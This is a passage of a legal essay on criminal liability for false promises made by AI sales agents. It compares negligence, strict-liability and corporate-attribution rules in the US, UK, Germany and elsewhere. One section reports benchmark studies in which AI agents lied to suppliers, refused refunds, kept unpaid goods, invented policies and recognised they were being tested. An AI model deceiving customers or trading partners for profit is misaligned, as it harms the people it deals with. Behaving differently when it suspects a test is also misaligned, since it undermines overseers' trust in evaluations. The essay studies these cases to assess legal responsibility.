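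They also predict that jurors will eventually develop a better sense of right and wrong in the use of AI agents, and may then see people like the hospital's managers as having acted "knowingly". That would be a bad way to solve the problem, because a manager who should have known something still didn't know it. If legislators want to punish such managers, they should say so in a statute.

### Deception offences that carelessness can satisfy

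A few legislatures have already done so. Section 17500 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a misdemeanour to make an untrue or misleading statement to the public in order to sell something, if the seller knew this or "by the exercise of reasonable care should" have known it. It also covers a person who causes someone else to make the statement. The maximum sentence is six months in jail and a $2,500 fine.

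This fits D quite well. D wanted to sell phones, made the agent available to the public and could have discovered the false promises with reasonable care. D's lawyer might argue that a private chat with one buyer isn't a statement to the public, or that D didn't "cause" a promise that nobody had asked for. Neither argument looks very strong, since anyone who visited the shop could use the agent, and it repeated the promise to 400 of them.

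Texas has an even closer match in its offence of deceptive business practices, which covers a materially false statement made in connection with a sale and requires only criminal negligence. The maximum sentence is a year in jail. Under the Model Penal Code's version, the seller has a defence if they prove that they did not deceive anyone knowingly or recklessly. D could use that defence, because D was only negligent.

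Section 264 of Germany's Criminal Code makes an exception for public subsidies. A person who gives false information about facts relevant to a subsidy through gross carelessness (*Leichtfertigkeit*) faces up to three years in prison, compared with a normal maximum of five for doing it intentionally. This offence could apply to a manager who let an agent fill in a subsidy application and submitted it unread. It would not cover D's case, because D's buyers were spending their own money.

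Money laundering is another exception. In Germany, a person who handles the proceeds of a crime can be guilty if they were grossly careless in failing to recognise where the proceeds came from. In the United Kingdom, bank staff and others in regulated businesses can commit an offence by failing to report money laundering that they had reasonable grounds to suspect. These offences are more useful against a payment company that processes Owner A's takings than against D, because on the facts assumed here nobody in D's shop committed fraud, so its takings are not the proceeds of fraud.

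Some consumer protection offences don't require even negligence.

### Agents that lied without instructions to lie

A negligence charge against D depends on whether a reasonable shop owner would have foreseen the lies. The answer changes as people learn more about AI agents. An owner in 2020 could have said that nobody had heard of sales software inventing a warranty, but since then researchers have published a good deal of evidence that agents lie to make money.

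Much of it comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent receives $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. The agent finds suppliers on the internet, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with customers who want refunds. It is told to maximise profits and warned that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance at the end. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

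Andon Labs tested three new models in September 2026, running each one six times alone and then all three in competition in four further games. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three lied to suppliers. Because models often misremember prices, the researchers counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made up the number on purpose.

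In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was paying its supplier $1.35 for each soda. It told a rival supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked for and failed to get, and the rival matched that price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its previous supplier's prices.

| Model | Average final balance, alone | What Andon Labs reported |
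|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

GPT-6 Astra, which is older than the other three models, made the most money without lying. So a profit target doesn't force an agent to deceive people, and the choice of model may matter as much as the instructions. A newer version is not necessarily more honest. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reported that three earlier Anthropic models had used deceptive practices such as lying about paying refunds, and that Opus 4.8 had largely stopped, though it still fixed prices. Opus 4.8's successor lied to a supplier about a competing offer, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

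The false refund promises are the closest to D's case because they deceived customers. Other agents simply kept the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 refunded customers only $8.54 over six competitive games. Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successes in a year-end review, according to the website Claude World. Opus 4.6 had also won a 40% discount by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from no one else.

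Another experiment came even closer to the case of a shop that misleads its buyers. Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, describes a May 2026 study from a corporate compliance programme at New York University. Agents in commercial simulations misrepresented product defects and made up company policies, which is much like giving a false warranty, without being told to. Nair goes too far in concluding that the agents were developing "internal intent", but a negligence case depends on whether a deployer could have expected such behaviour, not on whether the agents intended it.

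These results may not apply directly to a real shop, because nobody loses money in a simulation and the agents may realise this. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench, remembered details from the paper describing it and suspected that the companies it dealt with were fake. An agent might lie more freely to an imaginary supplier than to a real customer. It might also behave better because it suspects it is being tested, in which case a deployer's own tests would understate the risk. The instructions in early 2026 were also unusually focused on one goal, telling agents to do "whatever it takes" to maximise their balance.

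But D's instruction to maximise revenue was not so different, and it didn't tell the agent to be honest.

### What a reasonable owner would know

Few shop owners read AI benchmarks, and a court shouldn't expect them to, but by late 2026 the warnings had spread well beyond specialists. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reported in July that a co-founder of Andon Labs thought even the most advanced models could not be trusted to run real businesses without human supervision. A group of British regulators had published a paper on AI agents in March. The law firm Lewis Silkin told businesses that the troubling behaviour it described had so far appeared in simulations, but that the models involved were already in commercial use.

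The launch date therefore matters. A jury should be slower to convict an owner who launched an agent in early 2025, when Andon Labs had only just begun this work. By that August, the company had AI agents running seven real vending machines and was watching them for signs that they were scamming customers, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). This shows that a specialist firm took the risk seriously, but it doesn't prove that an ordinary retailer should have.

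A reasonable owner would also have to test more than whether the agent completes its tasks. EconoTimes' *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules* (2026) reported that agents completed 26,151 runs of simulated office tasks correctly but broke a safety rule in 2,589 of those runs, or about 10%. The failures were not specifically lies, but they suggest that an owner who checks only whether the agent takes orders and payments correctly could miss a serious problem.

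### Does opacity excuse the deployer?

Some criminal lawyers think that courts will often be unable to hold anyone responsible for harm caused by AI, even for negligence. They call these cases "negligence failures". A modern AI system learns its behaviour from data, and even its developers may not be able to explain why it did something. They argue that if experts can't predict what a system will do, a court can hardly blame a shop owner for failing to predict it.

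Awareness of a vague risk isn't enough for negligence. Everyone who uses a machine knows that it might go wrong somehow, and if that made a person negligent whenever harm followed, negligence would be no different from strict liability. The risk must be more specific, but it is hard to say how specific. A driver who knows that the brakes are faulty can picture the crash, whereas an AI agent could go wrong in countless ways.

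Supervision may not help much either. Kolt (2026), drawing on the law of principals and agents, warns that monitoring might not work when AI agents make decisions that nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. A person who reads 167 sales conversations a day will start to skim them.

One reply is that releasing an unpredictable system can itself be careless. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground is careless even if they can't predict which child it will bite. On this view, the less an owner understands about an agent, the more carefully they should limit what it can do, for example by having it answer warranty questions only with approved text.

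This reply is stronger for a sales agent than for a self-driving car. A car may have to react to a pedestrian within a second, before anyone can check its decision. A shop can delay a launch, read old conversations and correct any errors. It can also spot a false claim in a transcript, such as "this phone has a two-year warranty", without understanding how the agent works or why it made the claim.

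However, this reply could make every use of an advanced AI agent negligent, since all such agents are somewhat unpredictable. The careful Owner E would then be as guilty as D. The carelessness must instead consist of releasing the agent without reasonable precautions against a type of harm that people in the business could foresee. Such harms now seem to include false promises by a sales agent under pressure to sell. If D's agent had instead hidden a coded message in its receipts that crashed the buyers' phones, the negligence-failures argument would be much more persuasive.

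A negligence offence also gives deployers less reason to stay ignorant of what a system is doing, at least where the risk is obvious without looking inside the system.

### Owner D

D almost certainly committed no fraud under federal, English or German law, however careless D was. A prosecutor in California or Texas could charge D with a misdemeanour, but the Texas prosecutor would have to prove a gross departure from reasonable care.

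The prosecution's best evidence would be how easily D could have found the problem. If the lies were spread evenly, a random sample of 50 transcripts would have had an 87% chance of containing at least one. Reading them at two minutes each would have taken D less than two hours. D didn't do this at any point in 60 days, during which the agent took $3 million from customers.

D's best defence would be the developer's assurances. Suppose the developer advertised the agent as "tested for accuracy" and told retailers that it would never promise anything outside the shop's published terms. A small retailer who believed this might have been careless, but perhaps not grossly so, since shopkeepers routinely rely on suppliers' claims about card readers and tills. If the developer had instead told users in the manual to review conversations every week, D's failure would look much worse.

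A jury would also consider whether anything had put D on notice. One clear complaint about a missing warranty would make D's failure to read the transcripts much harder to excuse. But if D read the complaint, understood what it probably meant and still chose not to open the transcripts, the case would no longer be about negligence.

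## Offences that need no proof of fault

Owner E tested the sales agent carefully and monitored it but missed its false statements. A prosecutor can't prove intent, recklessness or even negligence on those facts, so any charge against E must be for a strict liability offence. Such offences are common in the law on food, drugs, pollution, licensing and consumer protection.

### Why some offences need no fault

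In 1849 a Connecticut court held that a tavern keeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even if he did not know the buyer was one. Massachusetts courts took the same view of people who sold adulterated milk. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the US Supreme Court traced the spread of these "public welfare offenses" to the industrial revolution. Powerful machines, fast traffic, crowded cities and the wide distribution of goods meant that one careless business could hurt many people.

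The case for strict liability is mostly practical. A customer can't test milk for contamination, but the dairy can. It may also be impossible to prove what anyone at a large dairy knew. The Court added that people who break such rules by accident could usually have avoided doing so with reasonable care, and that the penalties are usually small.

Some people could not have avoided committing the offence, though. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court considered a case about a poultry slaughterhouse where chickens had gone into a scalding tank alive. UKSC Blog reports that the Court held that the animal-welfare offences were strict and that prosecutors did not have to prove negligence. A business that kills thousands of birds a day will probably make such a mistake eventually, however careful it is. The same is largely true of an owner whose agent talks to 10,000 customers.

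### When courts require fault anyway

It takes a good deal to displace the presumption that a crime requires fault.

In 1948 Joseph Morissette took three tons of rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range in Michigan, in broad daylight, and sold them for $84. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge told the jury that this was no defence, and it convicted him of stealing government property. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because theft had always required intent, and Congress hadn't removed that requirement by leaving it out of the statute. The same reasoning should apply to fraud, which is also an old property crime with heavy penalties.

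The US Supreme Court's *Staples v. United States* (1994) concerned a newer offence. Harold Staples owned a rifle that someone had altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun. He said it had never fired automatically for him. The statute didn't mention knowledge, but the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew what made the rifle a machine gun. Owning a gun is normally lawful in the United States, so a gun owner, unlike the owner of a hand grenade, has no particular reason to expect strict regulation. The maximum sentence of ten years also suggested that Congress had not meant to punish innocent mistakes. Selling phones is at least as ordinary as owning a rifle, so an American court would be reluctant to read a vague statute with a long prison term as covering E.

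English courts also presume that an offence requires proof of fault unless Parliament must have intended otherwise. In *Sweet v Parsley* (1969), a teacher had let rooms in a farmhouse to tenants who smoked cannabis there without her knowledge. The House of Lords applied the presumption and quashed her conviction for managing premises used for smoking cannabis.

In *Gammon (Hong Kong) Ltd v A-G of Hong Kong* (1984), the Privy Council, the London court that hears some Commonwealth appeals, set out what can displace the presumption that an offence requires proof of fault. The statute must displace it clearly or by necessary implication, and must deal with a matter of social concern such as public safety. Strict liability must also encourage people to be more vigilant. The presumption is especially strong for offences that are "truly criminal". The builders in the case had departed from approved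 plans, and the court held that prosecutors didn't have to prove that the builders knew the change was material.

The condition about vigilance comes from earlier cases such as *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina*, in which a man had stayed in Singapore despite an order banning him. The prosecution had not proved that he knew about the order. The Privy Council allowed his appeal, since punishing people who can't know they are breaking the law doesn't help anyone to obey it. E could argue that convicting an owner who already takes every sensible precaution would be equally pointless. But that argument fails if the statute clearly makes the offence strict.

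### Prison without fault

English courts allow prison sentences for some strict liability offences. In *PWR v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2022), demonstrators had carried the flag of the Kurdistan Workers Party, a banned organisation. The UK Supreme Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that the demonstrators meant to arouse suspicion that they supported the party, although the offence carries up to six months in prison. In *R v Muhamad* (2002), the Court of Appeal applied the *Gammon* principles to a bankrupt who had gambled away money, and held that his offence, which carried up to two years in prison, was one of strict liability.

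American courts can do more than interpret a statute, because the constitutional guarantee of due process limits what legislatures can punish. The rule that Peterson and Nolette cite, against imprisoning people who are not personally blameworthy, mainly protects those convicted of somebody else's crime, such as the store president in Georgia. In a similar case in 1959, Pennsylvania's highest court struck out a tavern owner's jail sentence but let his fine stand.

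People have less protection when the forbidden conduct is their own. In *United States of America v. Austin DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit explained that a public welfare offence can require no proof of fault if the penalty is relatively small, conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation and Congress intended this. The court had earlier accepted a one-year maximum prison term as relatively small, but the Sixth Circuit rejected a felony with a two-year maximum. Canada's Supreme Court is stricter. Since 1985 it has not allowed a legislature to make imprisonment a possible penalty for an offence that gives the defendant no chance to show reasonable care, unless the legislature can justify doing so under the Charter of Rights.

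So it matters whether the sales agent is a tool or something more like an employee. If it is a tool, its false promises are E's own conduct, and a short sentence might be constitutional. E would have a better due-process argument if a court compared the agent to an employee.

### Responsible corporate officers

American food and drug law allows prosecutors to convict senior managers who did not know that their company was breaking it.

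The doctrine began with Joseph Dotterweich, who ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some of the drugs were adulterated or misbranded. The jury convicted him but not the company, and he received a $500 fine on each of three counts and 60 days' probation. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 by five votes to four. It acknowledged that the rule could be hard on managers, but thought it better to put the risk on them than on the public.

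John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found evidence of rats and mice in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, after the Food and Drug Administration had written to him about similar conditions in Philadelphia. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. A majority of the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction and his fine of $50 on each of five counts in *United States v. Park* (1975).

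Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. They did not have to prove that he took part in it or knew about it. An officer can argue in defence that they were "powerless" to prevent a violation. The officer must produce some evidence of this, but the government still has to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer had the power to prevent it.

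Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed with the rule but thought the jury instructions were circular. He read the majority as describing negligence, which seems fair, since the Court said the law punishes "neglect where the law requires care". In 1948 the Senate had voted to require wilfulness or gross negligence for these misdemeanours, but the change was dropped in negotiations with the House.

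The DeCosters received much harsher sentences. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Officials estimated that the company's contaminated eggs made about 56,000 Americans ill in 2010. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and the government accepted that they had not known the eggs were contaminated. But they had repeatedly received positive salmonella test results from the barns and hens, and before July 2010 they had tested the eggs only once. The judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

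The Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the men were punished for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, and that they had been negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender agreed only because of that negligence, which he thought *Park* required. Judge Clarence Beam, dissenting, objected to imprisoning people without a guilty mind and pointed out that neither Dotterweich nor Park had gone to prison. The decision therefore gives little support for jailing an officer who was careful.

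The doctrine wouldn't apply to the phone shop, because phones are not food, drugs, medical devices or cosmetics. But suppose an owner sold vitamin pills and let an agent write the labels. If the agent invented a health benefit, the owner could face a misbranding charge and up to a year in prison, even without knowing about the claim. If the owner intended to defraud or mislead, the maximum would be three years.

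### Britain's offences of misleading consumers

In the United Kingdom, a prosecutor could charge E under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, whose rules on unfair trading came into force in April 2025. These rules replaced and updated regulations from 2008, according to the UK government's *Technical note*.

A trader commits an offence by giving false or misleading information about a product if that information is likely to lead the average consumer to make a buying decision they otherwise wouldn't have made. The average consumer is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the trader was careless or knew the information was false. A false warranty on a phone is a clear example of this offence.

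The Act defines a "commercial practice" as any act or omission by a trader relating to the promotion or supply of a product. That could cover E's 400 remarks, though E's lawyer might argue that they were only stray remarks. In 2015, the European Court of Justice held under similar European rules that wrong information given to a single customer could be enough. British courts no longer have to follow that court's decisions, but a prosecutor can still use its reasoning.

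The Act has similar offences for misleading omissions, aggressive selling and most of the banned practices it lists. Only the offence of breaching professional diligence, meaning honest market practice or good faith in the trade, requires fault. The trader must know of the breach or be reckless about it. A trader who never considers whether there is a breach counts as reckless, even with no reason to suspect one. This definition is much wider than ordinary recklessness in English law, and would suit a case against Owner D, who never thought about what the agent might say.

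A magistrates' court can only impose a fine. In the Crown Court, the maximum is two years in prison, a fine or both. If the trader is a company, its officers are also guilty if they consented to or connived at the offence, or if it is attributable to their neglect. Prosecutors must start the case within three years of the offence and within one year of discovering it.

These rules can also be enforced through civil penalties. The Competition and Markets Authority, the national consumer regulator, can now enforce them directly, with fines of up to 10% of a corporate group's worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *Unfair trading with consumers* (2025).

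### The due-diligence defence

A trader charged with one of the Act's strict offences has a defence, but must prove that the offence was caused by somebody else's act or omission, reliance on information from somebody else, a mistake or accident, or something else beyond the trader's control. The trader must also prove that they took "all reasonable precautions" and exercised "all due diligence" to avoid committing the offence.

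The sales agent isn't "another person", so E can't blame the agent. E could argue that the false promises were due to an accident or a cause beyond E's control, or blame the developer. To blame the developer, E would normally have to identify it to the prosecution in writing at least seven clear days before the hearing.

The developer of an automated system could also be prosecuted. If a trader's offence is due to another person's act or omission, that person commits the offence too, even if the trader has a successful defence. The developer would then have to prove its own due diligence.

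The defence makes the trial mostly about whether the owner took reasonable care, which the owner has to prove. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, which have a similar structure, as negligence with the burden of persuasion reversed. If nobody kept records of how the agent was tested, their absence would help the owner in a negligence trial, where the prosecution has to prove carelessness beyond reasonable doubt, but would help the prosecution under the 2024 Act, where the owner has to show that reasonable care was more likely than not.

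This is fairer than it may sound, since the owner decides what to test and which records to keep. But the standard is demanding. In *Garrett v Boots* (1980), Boots, a pharmacy chain, had sold pencils containing too much lead. It had told its suppliers about the legal limit and received assurances, but it hadn't tested any samples. The court rejected its due-diligence defence, though it noted that a village shop might reasonably do less.

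### Comparable American misdemeanours

No general federal crime punishes an honest seller for a false statement about a phone. The Federal Trade Commission Act makes some false advertising a misdemeanour even without intent to defraud, but only for products such as food and drugs that may injure the buyer's health.

Some states go further and make untrue advertising a misdemeanour without requiring proof that the seller knew it was untrue. The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* proposed a model law of this kind in 1911, and many states adopted a version, although some added a fault requirement. Minnesota's covers untrue statements in an advertisement "of any sort" and mentions neither knowledge nor carelessness. The maximum sentence is 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. E could argue that a private sales chat isn't an advertisement, or that the court should apply the usual presumption of fault.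 E would also have a reason to compare the agent to an employee, because Minnesota's highest court ruled in 1986 that a restaurant owner could not be convicted for alcohol that a waitress had served to a minor.

Under New York's false advertising offence, sellers have a defence if they prove that they did not make the statement knowingly or recklessly. This defence is easier to establish than the British one, because even a careless seller can use it.

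Federal policy has also turned against strict liability. The White House's *Executive Order 14294* (2025) discourages criminal enforcement of federal regulations, especially where no fault is required, and directs agencies to consider civil enforcement instead. The law firm Sidley (2025) says the order revives and expands a policy from President Trump's first term that President Biden revoked in 2021. Another firm, Latham & Watkins (2025), thought its practical effects might be limited. The order doesn't bind state prosecutors.

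### Owner E

E committed no fraud, but in Britain the agent's false promises would probably be enough for a charge under the 2024 Act. Whether E was guilty would then depend on why E's checks had failed.

Suppose E tested the agent before launch and then read 50 random transcripts every ten days. The first five reviews found nothing. On day 54 the developer changed the agent without telling E, and it began to falsely promise a warranty in 40% of sales. It made all 400 false promises over the next six days. E found them at the day 60 review and switched the agent off. E would have a good defence, but the developer would have to account for the change.

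Suppose that the agent lied throughout the 60 days, and that E relied on a program that searched every transcript for the word "warranty". The agent had promised to "repair anything that breaks for two years", so the program found nothing. E made a real effort to check, and a jury might well refuse to call E's conduct gross negligence. But reading a few dozen random transcripts would probably have revealed the problem, and E might fail to prove that the shop took all reasonable precautions. E could then be guilty under the 2024 Act on evidence that would not support a negligence charge.

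The penalties are much lower than for fraud:

| Offence | What prosecutors must prove about fault | Maximum prison sentence |
|---|---|---|
| US wire fraud | Intent to defraud | 20 years, or 30 if it affects a bank |
| English fraud by false representation | Dishonesty, knowledge that the statement is or might be untrue, and intent to gain or cause loss | 10 years |
| Misleading action under the 2024 Act | Nothing, but the trader can prove due diligence | 2 years |
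| US food and drug misdemeanour | No knowledge or intent, though some judges require negligence | 1 year |
| Minnesota false advertising | Intent to sell, but apparently no fault about the falsehood | 90 days |

Even two years is a long sentence for an offence that requires no proof of fault. If E had narrowly failed to prove due diligence, a judge would have little reason to impose anything close to two years, and a fine would be much more likely. Owner A could face the same charge, and in A's case the maximum might well be too low.

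## Charging a company: attributed intent and failure to prevent fraud

Each of the five owners ran the phone shop alone, so a prosecutor had to examine only one person's intent. In a company with hundreds of staff, the person who wrote the agent's instructions may never have met the person who read its transcripts, so a prosecutor may prefer to charge the company. A court can't imprison a convicted company, but it can fine it and, as Slabe points out, put it on probation and make it run a supervised compliance programme.

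A company has no mind of its own, so fraud charges against it depend on attribution, the rules by which someone else's act and state of mind count as the company's.

### The American rule

Under US federal law, almost any employee's crime can count as the company's. The leading case is *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The railway published a price for carrying sugar to Detroit but secretly refunded part of it to favoured shippers, which was a federal crime. It argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction and a $108,000 fine because the manager who arranged the refunds had acted within his authority and for the railway's benefit. The Court said that without such a rule, "many offenses might go unpunished".

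Lawyers call this *respondeat superior*, or "let the master answer". The employee must commit the crime within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. The company can be liable whatever the employee's rank, and even if it had forbidden the conduct. In a 1972 case, a purchasing agent at a Hilton hotel in Portland, Oregon, threatened to stop buying from a supplier that wouldn't contribute to a local trade association. His managers had told him not to do this, and he admitted acting out of personal anger. An appeals court upheld Hilton's conviction anyway.

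A company's precautions therefore do not affect whether it is guilty, but prosecutors consider them when deciding whether to charge it, and judges consider them when setting the fine.

### Adding up what employees know

A company is harder to charge when no single employee knows enough to be guilty. In 1983 and 1984 a customer of the Bank of New England repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank didn't report these withdrawals, although the law required it to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. The trial judge told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew about the withdrawals and another knew the reporting rule, the bank knew both. The First Circuit upheld the bank's conviction in 1987, reasoning that large companies divide up knowledge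 and shouldn't escape liability by doing so.

Suppose one employee of the phone shop reads the transcripts and sees the agent promising a warranty, but assumes the shop offers one. Another employee knows there is no warranty but never sees a transcript. Under the First Circuit's approach, the company is treated as knowing that its agent is misleading buyers. But wire fraud also requires intent to defraud, and combining the two employees' states of mind doesn't supply it, because neither meant to cheat anyone.

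Other courts have been sceptical. In a 2009 decision against the tobacco company Philip Morris, quoted by Peterson and Nolette, the D.C. Circuit held that corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". A year later, in a civil case about false claims, the same court refused to let the government prove a company's knowledge by combining what several innocent employees knew. The American lawyers Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein argued in 1997 that *Bank of New England* was really about wilful blindness, because there was also evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to the reporting rules.

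The critics have the better argument where fraud is concerned. A company that fails to connect what two employees know about a warranty is badly organised, but it hasn't lied as a swindler does. A duty to report is different, because failing to put the information together is exactly what the law is meant to punish.

### English law: from directing minds to senior managers

English law long held that a company had the required state of mind only if a person who represented its "directing mind and will" had it. The Law Commission's *Corporate criminal liability* calls this the "identification principle". In practice, that person was usually a director.

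In the classic case, *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price, because the shop's manager hadn't checked the shelves. Tesco had a defence if it had taken proper care and the fault was "another person's". The House of Lords held that the manager, one of hundreds employed by Tesco, counted as "another person", so the company was not guilty.

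The rule favoured large companies, where directors are furthest from daily business. In 2018 English courts dismissed fraud charges against Barclays over money it had raised in 2008. Even its chief executive and finance director did not count as its directing mind for those deals, because the board had kept final authority over them. Every executive who later stood trial was acquitted.

Parliament relaxed the test for economic crimes from 26 December 2023, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a company was guilty if a senior manager committed a listed offence, including fraud, while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to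 manage, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities.

Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 replaced that provision on 29 June 2026 and applies the same test to every criminal offence, according to CMS's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. It covers companies of all sizes, and good compliance is no defence. A company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all offences* (2026). Because fraud was already on the 2023 list, the change matters more for other crimes, such as hacking.

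English law is now closer to American law and has the same drawback. If a regional director orders false advertising that the board has banned, the company is guilty of fraud even so. A junior employee's fraud still doesn't count as the company's.

### Culture and supervision

Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a prosecutor can show that a company authorised or permitted an offence without proving that any one manager was guilty, by proving that the company's corporate culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the offence. If the phone shop's managers praised high sales, ignored complaints and mocked colleagues who raised them, that would be evidence of such a culture.

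The Law Commission considered this approach before the 2023 reforms and rejected it. One difficulty is that fraud happens at a particular time, whereas a company's culture persists and may differ between departments. The approach also only partly solves the problem with software, because the Code still attributes the physical part of an offence to the company through an employee, agent or officer. An Australian prosecutor would therefore have to find a person whose conduct included the software agent's promises.

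Germany doesn't convict companies of crimes, but the authorities can fine them when managers fail to supervise properly. In 2018 prosecutors in Braunschweig fined Volkswagen €1 billion for poor supervision in the department that developed its diesel engines. The penalty was €5 million of that, and the rest stripped the company of its gains. A supervision rule would fit a company that leaves an automated sales agent unmonitored fairly well, but it still requires an underlying offence, and a false statement isn't fraud if nobody intended to deceive.

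### When software replaces the salesperson

Imagine the phone shop employs 50 sales assistants who invent a warranty in 400 of 10,000 sales. Each assistant knows the warranty doesn't exist and wants to make the sale. An American prosecutor could convict the company by proving what any one of them did. If the company replaces the assistants with a software agent that makes the same false claims to the same buyers, there may be nobody whose intent a court can attribute to the company.

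Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, described this gap on Oxford Law Blogs (2019). He argued that looking for a guilty programmer usually won't close it, because in most cases there isn't one. Carelessness by programmers would help only with offences that require only recklessness or negligence. He also worried that a company has a reason to automate too early if it is liable for its employees' lies but not for false statements generated by its software, since safe systems take years to build and test.

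That worry is probably overstated, since companies automate mainly to save money and can still face civil claims. But the gap exists in English law too. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* reports that the Commission has discussed a company whose AI system writes to investors without anyone checking each statement. If a statement is false, a prosecutor has to find a human who was dishonest about it.

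### Diamantis's proposal

For this purpose, Diamantis would treat the software as an employee. His proposal addresses the act and the state of mind separately.

The first question is who acted, which is often unclear when an automated system causes harm. In 2015 a robot at an American car parts plant entered an area where it wasn't supposed to be and crushed a worker, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies, but he had to find an earlier careless act by one of them that had led to her death, rather than simply claim that one of them had killed her. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) argued that the law lets companies act through employees because companies control and benefit from what employees do, and that the same reasons apply to software. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) defined an "employed algorithm" as one that a company substantially controls and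 substantially benefits from.

The phone shop's agent easily fits this definition because the shop sets the agent's goal, can switch it off at any time and keeps the revenue. A developer that hosts the agent and takes a commission on each sale might fit too, so a court may have to decide which company the software was working for.

Diamantis would infer a company's state of mind from patterns of behaviour. If the company used software in place of employees, a court would find the same state of mind as if employees had behaved that way, without needing proof that the software had thoughts.

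Suppose the agent could see the shop's real terms and mentioned the warranty only to buyers who were about to leave. If a human assistant did this, a jury would conclude that they meant to deceive. If the agent had instead read an old web page and mentioned the warranty to every tenth buyer, whether or not they hesitated, a jury would probably conclude that a human who did the same had made a mistake. Andon Labs similarly distinguished lies from mistakes in its vending-machine tests.

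Slabe calls the proposal "elegant" but objects that it ignores a company's structure and precautions, because a rule of attribution makes the company guilty of whatever its agent did. He also thinks a pattern may be hard to prove, and cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how complex and expensive such investigations are. Prosecutors would still have to fit the behaviour of software to the elements of a crime written for people. Slabe prefers a new offence based on failing to prevent harm.

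A pattern of 400 false promises in the shop's own records would be fairly easy to prove, but it would be much harder to infer anything from a single strange decision by an agent that had never behaved that way before.

The objection about precautions is more serious. If the careful Owner E ran a company, Diamantis's rule could make it guilty of wire fraud even though everyone in it had acted properly. He could reply that the existing American rule, under which Hilton was convicted, is just as harsh. But Hilton was held responsible for a person's wrongdoing, whereas E's company would be guilty of an intentional crime that no human being had intended. It would be fairer to make the company pay the buyers back than to convict it of fraud.

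In *Vicarious Liability for AI*, Diamantis (2023) listed criteria for rules that hold companies liable for algorithmic harm, and found that most available models failed them. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) proposes formal metrics for what a company that relies on AI knows, which auditors and courts could examine. Such metrics might help to show that a company had information about the lies, but they couldn't show that anyone wanted buyers to believe them.

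### Failure to prevent fraud

Britain already has an offence that does not require proof of what the company knew. Section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* makes a large organisation guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless the organisation had reasonable procedures to prevent such fraud. The offence took effect on 1 September 2025.

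An organisation is large if it met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million, and more than 250 employees. A parent company's figures include its whole group. The phone shop took $3 million in 60 days, a rate of about $18 million a year, so it falls well below the turnover threshold. A foreign company can commit the offence, but the fraud must have a British connection, such as a victim in the UK.

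The prosecution then has to identify an associated person. Employees, agents and subsidiaries count automatically, and so does anyone else who performs services "for or on behalf of" the organisation. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), distinguishes this from providing services *to* the organisation, as an outside lawyer or accountant does. A developer that only sells the shop its sales software is therefore probably not an associated person, but one that runs the shop's sales desk and deals with its customers might be.

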